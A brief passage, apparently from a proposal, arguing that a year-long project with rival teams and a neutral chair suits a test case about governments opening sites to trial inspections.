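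Rival teams suit a year-long project. The writing might take only about 100 hours, but the organisers need time to recruit the teams and a neutral chair. A year is also long enough for some of the teams' bets to resolve. For example, teams that started work on the test case in January 2029 would know by December whether both governments had opened a site to trial inspections.
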